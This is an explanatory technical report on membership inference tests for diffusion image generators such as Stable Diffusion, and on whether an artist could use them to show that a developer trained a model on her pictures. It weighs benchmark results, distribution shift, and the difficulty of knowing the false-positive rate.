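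The base checkpoint is also only an approximation of an OUT model. A true OUT model for the market picture would be fine-tuned on all the other pictures in the set, and that alone might lower its loss on the market picture. In the MS-COCO experiment, fine-tuning on other pictures barely lowered the loss, and the scores of non-members stayed close to zero. But works by one artist are much more alike than the pictures in MS-COCO. Fine-tuning a model on 19 of her ink drawings may well lower its loss on the twentieth too, because the model gets better at ink drawings in her style.

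The Pokémon set is the closest of the three to such a portfolio, and it gave the lowest true-positive rates, though they were still above 90%. It had only 417 non-members, so a false-positive rate of 1% means about four pictures wrongly flagged as members. There are too few non-members to show how the test would do at the stricter rate of 0.1%.

### Using other noise levels as the reference

Without a base checkpoint, a tester can still compare the model with itself. Joseph and Hoshen's second method, Temporal Self-Calibration, uses the picture's loss at other noise levels as the reference. A picture with a lot of fine detail tends to have a high loss across a wide range of levels, while training on it lowers the loss mostly within a narrower range. The test therefore looks for a dip:

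$$r(x)=\ell(x,\lambda)-\tfrac12\big[\ell(x,\lambda-\Delta)+\ell(x,\lambda+\Delta)\big]$$

Here *ℓ* is the logarithm of the loss, *λ* is the noise level where the dip should be deepest, and *Δ* is the distance to a level on either side. If difficulty multiplies the loss by the same factor at all three levels, the logarithm turns that factor into an added constant, which the subtraction cancels. In one comparison across eight models, the test found nearly 26% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, but without the logarithm it did worse than a plain loss threshold.

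Joseph and Hoshen measure noise by signal-to-noise ratio. Their three noise levels correspond to roughly 60, 190 and 430 on the 1,000-level scale that Nasr and colleagues used, so the middle one is well inside the range where LiRA worked best.

On CIFAR-10, Temporal Self-Calibration found 62.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 7% for a plain threshold. This was twice as many as the best earlier test in the comparison found. On two other photo collections, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10, it found only 12.3% and 9.6%. LiRA's 99% on CIFAR-10 after a similar number of passes suggests that reference models still improve detection considerably, although the two experiments used different networks.

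Self-calibration is also much weaker than comparison with a base checkpoint. It found about 30% of the training images for Stable Diffusion models fine-tuned on MS-COCO and Flickr30k, even though Joseph and Hoshen trained these models in ways that should have made detection easier. They didn't mirror any images, and they trained the MS-COCO model for three times as many steps as in the base-checkpoint experiment.

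Both methods depend on choosing a good noise level. When Joseph and Hoshen lowered the level for PIA, an earlier test, from its usual 500 to between about 250 and 300, its true-positive rate on MS-COCO rose from 2.8% to 17.4%. The best level depends partly on whether the developer's training loss measures errors in the predicted noise, in the clean image or in a combination of the two. Joseph and Hoshen chose levels using separate models whose training images they knew. An artist's expert would have to do the same, or assume that a level that works on one model also works on another.

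Do and Alabi's test also needs no reference models, and it addresses a weakness that calibration does not fix. They worked out that a perfect denoiser trained on a fixed set of pictures would guess the clean image by taking a weighted average of those pictures, with most of the weight on the ones closest to the noisy input. If the photographer's picture was in the set and has no close neighbours, that average is almost exactly her picture. But the average can also be close to her picture by coincidence when the set doesn't include it but does include a dozen others that resemble it.

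A test that only measures how well the model reconstructs the picture would confuse the two cases. Do and Alabi therefore also estimate the spread of the contributing pictures, which is small in the first case and large in the second. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their test found up to three times as many CIFAR-10 members as earlier tests, and can work with as few as two queries.

### How much the training recipe matters

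The STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet models made about as many passes over their pictures as the CIFAR-10 model did, around 4,000, so repetition does not explain why detection was so much harder. They did have twice as many pictures to learn. Joseph and Hoshen also tried shorter training, and training without mirrored copies. For self-calibration, the true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1% were:

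| Collection | Pictures used in training | 2,000 passes, with mirroring | 4,000 passes, with mirroring | 2,000 passes, no mirroring | 4,000 passes, no mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | 20.6% | 62.3% | not reported | not reported |
| STL-10 | 50,000 | 3.3% | 9.6% | 38.2% | 56.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50,000 | 2.8% | 12.3% | 45.9% | 77.1% |

Mirroring the training images, a routine practice, reduced detection on STL-10 from 57% to under 10%. Pang and colleagues also found that mirroring lowered the average accuracy of their gradient test from 99% to 79%, and that a stronger set of random alterations lowered it to about 50%, the same as guessing.

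This is consistent with Jebreel and Sánchez's finding that LiRA's success against classifiers closely followed the ratio of a model's loss on new images to its loss on training images. Mirroring keeps that ratio down because the model has to fit more versions of each picture and is less likely to learn any one of them exactly.

Results on fine-tuned models depend just as much on how the models were trained. In *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the same three collections that Joseph and Hoshen used. CLiD detected about 6% to 7% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 44% to 65% in Joseph and Hoshen's experiments.

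For MS-COCO, both groups used 2,500 pictures and made a similar number of passes over them, about 80 for Joseph and Hoshen and 100 for Cha and colleagues. But Joseph and Hoshen used small batches and updated the weights 50,000 times, while Cha and colleagues used batches of 256 pictures and updated the weights only 1,000 times. Since each update was roughly the same size, Joseph and Hoshen's model had much more opportunity to fit individual pictures.

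Cha and colleagues did not try Joseph and Hoshen's base-checkpoint test on their models, so its near-perfect results may depend on the heavier training. They tried PFAMI, which measures how a model's loss changes when the tester crops the picture, and corrected it using the base model. It found only 3% to 7% of members. This shows that having the base checkpoint doesn't guarantee success, but not that Joseph and Hoshen's test would also fail, because PFAMI uses a different signal.

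Their own test, LoFIT, identified 27% to 48% of members on these models and 35% to 72% on the larger SD-XL model. It compares the model's noise prediction under the picture's true caption with its predictions under other captions, and checks whether moving slightly towards one of the others would reduce the error. For a member, training has already fitted the prediction to the true caption, so such a move reduces the error less.

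LoFIT also needs the caption used in training. When Cha and colleagues substituted captions written by another AI model, LoFIT's AUC on Flickr30k fell from 0.935 to 0.641. It would therefore work much less well for an artist without the original captions than the main results suggest.

The training sets in all these experiments were small, from 416 to 50,000 pictures, and the models made dozens to thousands of passes over each set. The experimenters also split the images into members and non-members at random. Large generators pretrained on web images use larger training sets and make fewer passes over them, and tests that work well here do much worse on these generators.

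### Disputes that resemble these experiments

The real disputes closest to these conditions involve models fine-tuned to imitate particular artists. *StyleProtect* (2025) describes one in which somebody used DreamBooth, a publicly available technique, to fine-tune a diffusion model on a small set of works by the American illustrator Hollie Mengert. *AnyPattern* (2024) describes a popular model on the sharing site Hugging Face that its creator tuned on the work of six comic artists, and reports Mengert's objections. One was that she had made some of the pictures for clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House, who hold the copyright.

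In a case like this, the training set is small, the model trains on each picture many times, and both the fine-tuned model and its base may be free to download. If they are, the artist can run the base-checkpoint test on her own pictures. She might also be able to afford a proper likelihood-ratio test. *AnyPattern* puts the cost of a DreamBooth model at under a dollar, with as few as five artworks, so 64 reference models might cost less than $64. She would still have to guess the training recipe and find pictures to stand in for the rest of the training set.

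In *CGI-DM*, Wu, Hua and colleagues (2024) set up an experiment much like such a dispute. They took 20 pictures by each of 20 artists from WikiArt, an online art collection, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on half of each artist's pictures. Members and non-members were therefore by the same artist, which makes the comparison fairer than one with unrelated pictures, because any general improvement at the artist's style affects both groups. They also took care to exclude near-duplicates, since a close copy of a held-out picture in the training half would have made it unclear whether that picture counted as a member.

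Their test uses the same difference between base and fine-tuned losses, but to produce visible evidence. The software deletes part of a picture, then repeatedly adjusts what is left so that the fine-tuned model denoises it better and the base model worse. If the missing details reappear, the fine-tuned model was probably trained on the picture. Wu and colleagues report high accuracy and argue that this evidence is easier to explain in court than a loss value. But with only ten held-out pictures per artist, the experiment can't establish a very low false-positive rate for any one artist.

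If the person who fine-tuned the model offers it only as a service, the artist cannot measure its loss. *Noise as a Probe* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this situation that uses the public base model. The test runs the base model's denoising process in reverse to turn the artist's picture into starting noise that still carries faint traces of it. The fine-tuned model then generates an image from that noise, and the test measures how close the result is to the original. The test found up to 21.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, but it works only if the service lets users supply their own starting noise.

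A test that uses only prompts finds fewer members. Cha and colleagues ran the prompt-based test of Qi and colleagues on their own fine-tuned models, and it found between 1.3% and 1.9% of members at the same false-positive rate. However, Qi and colleagues had designed the test for pretraining data.

The base model may itself have trained on some of the artist's pictures, if a crawler collected them from the web. Joseph and Hoshen point out that their test measures only what changed between the two checkpoints. A positive result would be evidence against the person who fine-tuned the model, but it would not show whether the company that built the base model had also used her work.

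## Does it work on large generators trained on web images?

In pretraining, a generator typically processes each picture about once, among hundreds of millions or billions of others. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2023) describes Stable Diffusion as having 890 million weights and being trained on 2.3 billion images, or less than half a weight per picture. The CIFAR-10 models that Do and Alabi tested have about 35 million weights and were trained on 25,000 pictures, or about 1,400 weights per picture.

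A picture that the model processes once contributes to a single adjustment of the weights, and many thousands of adjustments for other pictures follow, so the model probably retains very little about it. Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, point out that the resulting drop in loss may be smaller than the variation from random noise. A tester can reduce that variation by averaging over more draws of noise, but differences in image difficulty remain. In Nasr and colleagues' experiment, even LiRA identified only 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, after about 200 passes over the training data.

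Some pictures appear more often in the training data because many websites host them. Dubiński and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% of the images in Stable Diffusion's main source of training data are duplicates. A widely copied photograph may therefore be easier to detect than one that appears only on the photographer's own site.

### The cost of reference models

LiRA corrects for image difficulty, but it needs reference models trained much as the target was. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* that training one reference model for RAR-XXL, an image generator with 1.5 billion weights, would take more than 1,500 hours on an A100, a processor common in data centres. At 1,500 hours each, the 16 reference models that Nasr and colleagues used would take 24,000 hours. The 256 that Carlini and colleagues used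 for classifiers would take 384,000 hours, or about 44 years on a single processor.

RAR-XXL is a relatively cheap case. It was trained on ImageNet, which is far smaller than the collections used to train large web-image generators, and it isn't a diffusion model. For Stable Diffusion, Dubiński and colleagues estimate that one training run takes 80,000 A100-hours and costs $600,000. At that price, 16 reference models would cost $9.6 million and 256 would cost about $154 million. If computing now costs a tenth as much, 256 would still cost about $15 million.

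The methods that need less computation don't solve the problem. RMIA can work with one reference model, but that model still requires a full training run. Joseph and Hoshen's comparison with a base checkpoint works for fine-tuning because a trained model already exists just before the disputed training. Pretraining starts from random weights, so there is no earlier trained model to compare with.

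Researchers have therefore tried tests that need less computation on large generators. Weak results from these tests don't show how well full LiRA would do. The closest evidence comes from Hayes and colleagues' work on language models, where LiRA did better than guessing but had only modest success.

### An early success with SecMI

In 2023 a cheap test seemed to work on Stable Diffusion. Duan, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?*, introduced SecMI, which avoids random noise altogether. It uses the model's own predictions to move the picture step by step to a chosen noise level *t*. It then moves the result one step further, brings it back, and measures the error of this round trip:

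$$e_t(x)=\left\|\psi(\phi(\tilde x_t))-\tilde x_t\right\|^2$$

Here *x̃<sub>t</sub>* is the picture at noise level *t*, *φ* is the step towards more noise and *ψ* is the step back. The error should be smaller for pictures the model trained on. SecMI needs about a dozen queries per picture and no reference models.

Duan and colleagues tested SecMI on Stable Diffusion using 2,500 members from LAION, the collection of web images and captions on which the model was trained, and 2,500 non-members from MS-COCO. SecMI had an AUC of 0.707 on version 1.4 and 0.701 on version 1.5. On both versions, it identified about 18.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Duan and colleagues concluded that the test remains effective for large-scale pretraining.

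A comparison with their small CIFAR-10 model should have raised doubts about the Stable Diffusion result. That model had made many passes over its training pictures, yet the same version of SecMI found only 9% of members at that false-positive rate. The test seemed to be twice as good at finding pictures that Stable Diffusion had processed about once, although its AUC was lower there, as expected.

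The likely explanation is that LAION and MS-COCO contain different kinds of picture. LAION's images come from a crawl of the web and include product shots, posters and paintings, while MS-COCO consists of photographs of everyday scenes. A product on a white background may be easier to denoise than a cluttered kitchen, whether or not the model trained on either. This is distribution shift, a systematic difference between members and non-members that training did not cause. Duan and colleagues had avoided it in their small-model experiments by splitting each collection at random.

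Distribution shift between the training images and the comparison images makes a benchmark useless for the photographer's question. Her pictures come from the web, so a test that had only learned to tell web pictures from MS-COCO photographs would tend to flag them even if the developer had never trained on them.

### Checking the benchmark without the model

A simple way to detect this problem is to try to separate the two groups without using the target model. If a program can do so from the pictures alone, a membership test might be relying on the same differences.

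Liang and You trained an ordinary image classifier on LAION and MS-COCO pictures labelled as members and non-members, then tested it on new pictures from the same two collections. It correctly flagged 90% of the members and wrongly flagged 12% of the non-members, for an average accuracy of 89%. The classifier had no access to Stable Diffusion, yet it was much more accurate than SecMI, a test meant to reveal what Stable Diffusion had trained on. SecMI's best average accuracy in Duan and colleagues' experiment was 66%.

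This means the 18.5% figure is not evidence that SecMI detected training, though SecMI may still have detected some. A benchmark that passes the check can still be unsound, because a classifier can miss a difference that affects the model's loss.

### LAION-mi

A random split would avoid distribution shift, but Stable Diffusion's developers did not set aside a random part of LAION as non-members. Dubiński and colleagues built a substitute called LAION-mi. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on LAION images with English captions, so they looked for non-members among images from the same web crawl whose captions LAION's creators had machine-translated into English. For both groups, they used only images that an automatic scorer had rated above 5 for visual appeal, to match the developers' cut-off.

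Many of these candidates also appeared in the English part of LAION, which would make them members after all. For each one, Dubiński and colleagues retrieved up to 40 similar images and discarded the candidate if the closest English-captioned match was too similar. This removed about 75% of the candidates. They then examined 300 of the remaining images by hand and found no duplicates, so by a standard statistical rule, probably fewer than 1% of the remaining images are duplicates.

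The captions were also a problem, because a simple classifier could tell the translated ones from the originals with 90% accuracy. Dubiński and colleagues trained classifiers to separate the two groups and kept only the members whose captions the classifiers mistook for translations. They repeated this three times, reducing about 5 million members to 40,000. Afterwards, a classifier did little better than chance on either captions or images. Qi and colleagues later checked LAION-mi themselves and got 53.3% accuracy.

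The benchmark still has weaknesses. Its members are unusual, since their captions had to resemble machine translations. Some may not be members, because LAION stores links to images, not the images themselves. About 10% of the links were dead when Dubiński and colleagues tried them, and a link that works now could have been dead, or led to a different picture, when the developers downloaded their training set. Images wrongly labelled as members would make every test look somewhat worse than it is.

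The results on LAION-mi were far below those on fine-tuned models. Dubiński and colleagues ran the same tests on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on a copy that they had fine-tuned on 633 Pokémon pictures. All the figures are true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1%, so random guessing would score about 1%:

| Test | Access needed | LAION-mi, original model | Pokémon, fine-tuned model |
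|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss threshold | Full model | 1.9% | 80.9% |
| Loss with mismatched noise levels | Full model | 2.5% | 97.3% |
| Error after partial denoising | Full model | 2.4% | 99.5% |
| Similarity of an image generated from the caption | Prompts only | 0.35% | 12.0% |

The best of these tests on LAION-mi gives the network the wrong noise level for the picture, on the theory that the model should handle this mismatch better for pictures it trained on. A classifier that combined several measurements from this test did slightly better, at 2.75%, but the difference is well within the variation between runs.

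Dubiński and colleagues also tried an approximation of LiRA that needs less computation because it doesn't train new models. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for a single step on one picture and recorded how much the loss on that picture changed. They did this for many known members and non-members to get two distributions, then computed how much more likely a new picture's change was under the member distribution than under the non-member one. This found 2.2% of members. It is a likelihood-ratio test, but it lacks one of LiRA's main strengths because it uses the same two distributions for every picture instead of estimating a pair for each.

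The results also varied a great deal with the choice of pictures. Each evaluation used 500 members and 500 non-members, so a false-positive rate of 1% allowed only five false alarms. Some random selections gave results almost ten times better than others, so a single lucky selection could make a useless test look promising. Dubiński and colleagues therefore averaged over 100 selections.

### CopyMark

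Liang and You extended this work to more models with a benchmark called CopyMark. It includes Stable Diffusion 1.5, with members and non-members from the same two parts of LAION that Dubiński and colleagues used. The benchmark also covers CommonCanvas-XL, trained on openly licensed images, and Kohaku-XL, a version of the SD-XL generator that its developer fine-tuned on 5.2 million comic images. Liang and You report that all three were trained for only one pass over their training images.

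The Kohaku-XL experiment is useful because its members and non-members come from the same comic collection. The CommonCanvas-XL experiment is less well controlled because its non-members come from MS-COCO, although Liang and You found its members and non-members much harder to tell apart than LAION and MS-COCO images.

They tested SecMI, PIA and PFAMI, which all rely on denoising errors. These are the true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1%:

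| Target model | Members and non-members | SecMI | PIA | PFAMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION and MS-COCO | about 30% | about 30% | 21% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION and LAION | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| CommonCanvas-XL | Licensed images and MS-COCO | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Kohaku-XL | Comics and comics | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

The first two rows cover the same model and tests. Replacing the MS-COCO photographs with LAION images that the model had not trained on reduced SecMI and PIA from about 30% to roughly the rate of random guessing.

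Liang and You also ran Pang and colleagues' gradient test, which had found nearly every member when used on a small model. The test's classifier perfectly separated the members and non-members it was trained on. But on new LAION pictures, it flagged 70% of the members and 27% of the non-members, at a threshold meant to limit false positives to 1%. Such a test would be useless for supporting an accusation, because it would flag about 270 of the photographer's 1,000 pictures even if the developer had used none of them.

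The gradients may still contain some real evidence of training. On the same LAION pictures, the gradient test did clearly better than the classifier that used only the images, without the model or captions, which flagged 46% of members and 39% of non-members. But if the translated captions still differed from the originals, the gradient test could have detected that difference rather than training. On Kohaku-XL, where translation was not an issue, the gradient test flagged 57% of members and 42% of non-members. Its average accuracy was 57%, barely better than the image-only classifier's 56%.

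A classifier that did not use the model was right 56% of the time, but it should have been right about half the time if the comics had been split at random. With 5,000 test pictures, the difference is too large to be chance, so even this relatively clean benchmark probably contains a small distribution shift.

### DIME and LoFIT

Several tests from 2026 do better than earlier ones, but the strongest result comes from a generator with about 550 million weights trained on ImageNet, not from a web-scale model. Do and Alabi tried DIME, their test based on what a perfect denoiser would predict, on this generator. At a false-positive rate of 1%, DIME found 15.3% of members with 11 queries per picture and 14.3% with two. The best earlier test in the comparison found 9.3%.

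ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.3 million photographs, far fewer than the hundreds of millions of web images used to pretrain large generators. A plain loss threshold had an AUC of 0.81 on this model, compared with close to 0.5 on LAION-mi, so this task was much easier. The non-members came from ImageNetV2, which other researchers assembled separately to resemble ImageNet, so some of the separation between members and non-members could be due to differences between the two collections.

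The results were also unstable at the low false-positive rate. When Do and Alabi ran the best earlier test with 30 queries instead of 10, its true-positive rate fell from 9.3% to 1.9%, although more queries should make a test more reliable. DIME didn't have this problem, but it needs the model's noise predictions and a set of known members and non-members for tuning.

Cha and colleagues tested their method, LoFIT, on web-scale pretraining. LoFIT compares the model's predictions under different captions, so it could produce a false signal if original captions fit their pictures systematically better or worse than translated ones. Cha and colleagues therefore selected 6,400 members and 6,400 non-members from LAION-mi so that captions fit the images about equally well in both groups.

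On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LoFIT had an AUC of 0.602 and found 10.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, where random guessing would find 5%. On the fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, its AUC was between 0.896 and 0.954. LoFIT's comparisons on the fine-tuned models included rewritten captions, but these lowered its AUC to 0.573 on LAION-mi. The main result there uses only random captions and an empty one.

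For each picture in this set-up, LoFIT needs 384 runs of the network and the original caption. When Cha and colleagues replaced the original captions with machine-written ones, the AUC on LAION-mi fell to 0.546.

### Testing through a website

A service such as Midjourney gives users only finished images, so they cannot apply a plain loss threshold, LiRA, SecMI, PIA, PFAMI, DIME, LoFIT or the gradient test to it. Duan and colleagues acknowledge in their SecMI paper that companies normally offer diffusion models as closed services, which are unlikely to reveal the intermediate results SecMI needs.

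Qi and colleagues designed their test, SD-MIA, for this situation. They assume that a model trained on a picture has linked it to a group of similar captions, so the model should still generate something close to the original when the caption changes slightly. If the model did not train on the picture, the same changes should produce images less like the original.

The tester uses a language model to write new versions of the caption, some changing only the wording, some adding a style such as "oil painting", and some changing the subject. She has the service generate ten images for each version and measures how similar they are to her picture, comparing both the images themselves and automatic descriptions of them. For each kind of rewrite, she averages the highest similarity scores, because a generator may reproduce a training picture only occasionally. She then combines the three averages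 and subtracts the corresponding score for the original caption.

Qi and colleagues report that SD-MIA achieved an AUC of about 0.66 on LAION-mi for Stable Diffusion 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it identified 16.7%, 15.8% and 13.7% of members respectively. It worked slightly less well when they replaced the original captions with machine-written ones.

Their figures for the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 are a little higher, with an AUC of 0.67 and a true-positive rate of 18.3%, but they come from a different benchmark, in which the members were LAION images and the non-members were photographs posted on Flickr after January 1, 2025. A classifier could barely separate the two groups, with an accuracy of 51.8%. Yet SecMI had an AUC of 0.35 and a plain loss threshold 0.42, both well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model evidently denoised the new Flickr photographs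 more accurately than the LAION images, so the groups probably differ in a way the classifier did not detect.

Qi and colleagues tested the closed models DALL-E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o on the same two groups and reported that SD-MIA beat the best earlier prompt-based test on all three. But they could only assume that the models had been trained on the LAION images. The false-positive rate on newer photographs may also differ from the rate on older ones. These experiments show that the test can run on a commercial service, but they are weak evidence of how accurate it is there.

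Cha and colleagues ran SD-MIA and several other tests on their own selection of LAION-mi pictures, which allows a more direct comparison. The target model was Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Test | What the tester needs | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecMI | Noise predictions | 0.512 | 6.3% |
| PFAMI | Noise predictions | 0.516 | 6.6% |
| PIA | Noise predictions | 0.521 | 7.2% |
| Plain loss threshold | Noise predictions | 0.527 | 7.2% |
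| CLiD | Noise predictions and caption | 0.557 | 7.5% |
| SD-MIA | Prompts and finished images | 0.571 | 11.2% |
| LoFIT | Noise predictions and caption | 0.602 | 10.1% |

SD-MIA's AUC was much lower than the 0.66 Qi and colleagues reported for the same model. The two groups used different selections of pictures and may have used different settings, so it isn't clear which figure is more representative. SD-MIA still found slightly more members than LoFIT at this false-positive rate, though it needs much less access.

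In these studies, the highest true-positive rate on matched web images is therefore 16.7%, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Qi and colleagues measured it with SD-MIA on Stable Diffusion 1.2. At those rates, the test would flag about 167 of the photographer's 1,000 pictures if the developer had trained on all of them, and about 50 if the developer had trained on none. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best results are still from 2023, when Dubiński and colleagues identified 2.5% to 2.8% of members on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

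## Can the false-positive rate be known?

Qi and colleagues measured SD-MIA's false-positive rate on Stable Diffusion, using a benchmark that labels the images not used in training. To accuse Midjourney, the photographer would need the rate for her own pictures on Midjourney's model. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody outside the company can find that rate, and that a membership test on ordinary pictures therefore cannot prove that a developer trained a large commercial model on them. They apply the same argument to future tests, including more sensitive ones.

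### Two possible worlds

The probability of a false positive depends on what the model would have been like without the picture. In a laboratory experiment this is clear, because the researchers drew the training images at random from a known pool and can do so again. For a commercial model, "a model trained without this picture" could mean one trained on everything else the developer collected, on a completely different collection, or on a collection that includes the next frame from the same shoot.

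Zhang and colleagues make the phrase precise with a thought experiment. Suppose the developer's crawler collected the photographer's picture, and the developer tosses a fair coin before training. The developer trains on the whole collection if the coin lands heads, and removes that one picture first if it lands tails. The coin stands in for the accidents and decisions that determine in practice whether a picture is used, such as a crawler error or a filter for copyrighted work. The null hypothesis is that the coin landed tails, and the photographer has to show that this is implausible.

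The false-positive rate is the probability that the test flags the picture in that world:

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\Pr_{f\sim\mathrm{Train}(D\setminus\{x\})}\big[\,T(f,x)\in S\,\big]$$

Here *D* is everything the developer collected, *x* is the picture, *f* is the model that training produces, *T* is the test's score and *S* is the range of scores at which the tester flags a picture. The picture stays fixed and the model varies, because training is partly random. A rate of 1% means that if the developer trained 1,000 models without the picture, the test would flag the picture for about ten of them.

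The direct way to measure the false-positive rate is to train models without the picture and count how often the test flags it. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training set, and usually doesn't know the training recipe either. Suppose she knew both and trained 300 such models. If the test flagged the picture on none of them, she could say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce 300 clean results only about 5% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues estimate that one training run for Stable Diffusion costs $600,000, so 300 runs would cost $180 million. Fitting a bell curve to the scores from fewer models would be cheaper, but the answer would then depend on the assumed shape of the curve's tail.

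### Pictures from after the model's training

Testers normally estimate the rate by collecting pictures that they know the developer did not use, often because the pictures are newer than the model, and counting how many the test flags. The danger is distribution shift, because newer pictures may show different events, fashions and camera styles.

A membership test can produce false positives when the known non-members are a poor comparison for the work being tested. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested groups of 13 scientific papers that a language model had not trained on. When they used posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange as the known non-members, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

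Zhang and colleagues have a further objection, which would apply even if the newer pictures were comparable. The false-positive rate they want is how often the test would flag one picture across many models trained without it, but the estimate comes from trying many pictures on one model. They illustrate the difference with what they call a "bad" model. Suppose a model trained without the photographer's picture has a loss on it of either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and a loss of 1 on every other non-member. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 has a true false-positive rate of 1/2 for her picture, but a tester who tries it on other non-members will estimate the rate as 0, however many pictures they use.

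Some tests come with a mathematical guarantee, but it does not cover variation between training runs. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) proves that its test, which compares items with a calibration set, has at most a chosen probability of flagging a non-member. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) limits the share of wrong identifications in a selected group, assuming that the tester has confirmed non-members, such as private data or photos from after the training cutoff. Both methods compare items on a single trained model, so neither can show how the score on one picture would vary if the developer trained the model again.

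### Matched non-members

To reduce distribution shift, a tester can compare works published just before the model's cutoff date with works published just after it. Zhang and colleagues accept that this can help, but they think it makes the test much less useful. The photographer could test only the pictures she posted in the last few weeks before the cutoff. She would also have to trust the cutoff date, which may be wrong because some developers add newer data without announcing a new one.

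The recent pictures may also be the ones the developer is least likely to have used. A cutoff date is the date of the newest material in the training set, and the crawler may have visited her site a year earlier. Pictures that have been online longer have also had more time to spread to other sites, which makes them easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues point to a study of the language model OpenLLaMA that compared scientific papers from the month before its cutoff with papers from the month after. Simple classifiers couldn't tell the two groups apart. But if the developers collected the scientific papers months before the cutoff, neither group was in the training set.

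LAION-mi avoids the problem with dates, but only because LAION's index is public. Nobody outside Midjourney has such an index for its models.

### Unpublished versions

The photographer could also use pictures that she never published. Suppose she took ten similar frames of a street market and posted only one. If the model has a much lower loss on the posted frame than on the others, that seems to be good evidence that the model trained on it. However, she probably posted the best frame, and a model may have a lower loss on a sharper or better-composed picture whether or not it trained on it.

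She could avoid that by choosing the frame at random, but Zhang and colleagues argue that publication changes the training data. In their example, J.K. Rowling picks Harry Potter's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A language model trained on none of the books would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the same text with "Leo Osborne" in it, because the web is full of reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require rewriting all of that material with the other name and retraining the model.

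This effect should be small for an obscure photograph that nobody copied or discussed. It could be large for a famous one, but some of what Zhang and colleagues would count as false positives might not matter to the photographer. If the developer removed the file from her website and kept ten reposts of it, a positive result would be wrong about that file but right that the developer had used copies of her picture. A positive result caused by paintings or other photographs that her picture inspired might not show even that, because a model could learn from those without training on any copy of her work.

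### How serious is the "bad" model problem?

The example is logically sound, but it depends on her picture being unlike the others. Suppose the model behaves this way on only one picture in 1,000, and that picture is hers. The chance of a false positive on a picture picked at random is then only 0.05%. Zhang and colleagues agree that an average over pictures gives the right rate if somebody chose the picture at random beforehand and the choice had no effect on the model. Specially planted marks can meet this condition, but the photographer's ordinary pictures do not, so she has to argue that they are typical of the comparison set.

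*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by analysing training the way a medical trial analyses a drug. Each picture has two possible scores, one if the developer trains on it and one if not, and a single model reveals only one of them. A tester with one model therefore can't know the effect of training on a particular picture, but she can estimate averages over many pictures. If members and non-members differ, she can correct the averages for recorded characteristics. This works only if those characteristics account for everything that affects both membership and the score. Every picture must also have had some chance of being in the training set and some chance of being left out, which rules out pictures taken after the cutoff.

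There is evidence that the false-positive rate for particular pictures can be much higher than the average. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) took the images that a test rated most likely to be members and searched another collection for non-members that resembled them. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, LiRA had a false-positive rate of about 0.01% on ordinary non-members and about 1.1% on the lookalikes, roughly 100 times as high. The rate for lookalikes was about 32 times as high on a simpler classifier, but only three times as high on a model trained on house numbers.

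Rezaei and Liu imagine a trial in which the accused developer shows the judge that the test also flags lookalikes like these, which are demonstrably absent from the training set. They compare this with DNA evidence, where experts calculate the chance of a coincidental match for the relevant population because genetic variants are more common in some groups than in others. By the same reasoning, the photographer's expert should measure the false-positive rate on pictures that closely resemble hers, preferably including unpublished ones from the same shoots, because a low rate on a general collection of web images would be easy to challenge.

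### When someone can retrain the model

The developer, or an expert with a court order, could in principle train the model again without the picture. But this usually requires a copy of the training set, and anyone who has that can search it for the picture. Retraining would be most useful when the records are nearly complete but lack the one fact in dispute. For example, a developer might have kept LAION's list of links but not the images, so nobody can tell whether the link to the photographer's picture worked on the day of the download.

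Banaei and colleagues came close to carrying out the coin-toss experiment on a real model. They used OLMo 2 1B, a language model for which the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data, code and intermediate versions. They repeated the last main stage of its training, which processes 50 billion tokens, or word fragments. For each of 7,814 pairs of documents matched for subject and difficulty, they tossed a coin to decide which document to insert into the training data. The institute's own run used the same data in the same order without the insertions, so it served as the control.

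Even with this almost ideal comparison, the test found only 3.8% of the new documents that the model had processed once, at a false-positive rate of 1%. With a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, it found 3.7%, so an expert would not need to reproduce every random choice in the original run. The test would miss most documents like these even if its false-positive rate were known.

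The experiment also shows that retraining a model is not enough to set the right threshold. One version of the test measured each document's change in standard errors. A textbook cutoff that should have flagged 1% of the non-members flagged 48%. Training on thousands of inserted documents had also made the model better at related documents it never trained on. For scientific papers, this indirect effect was almost twice as large as the effect of training on the paper itself. Banaei and colleagues needed the matched non-members to set a threshold that worked.

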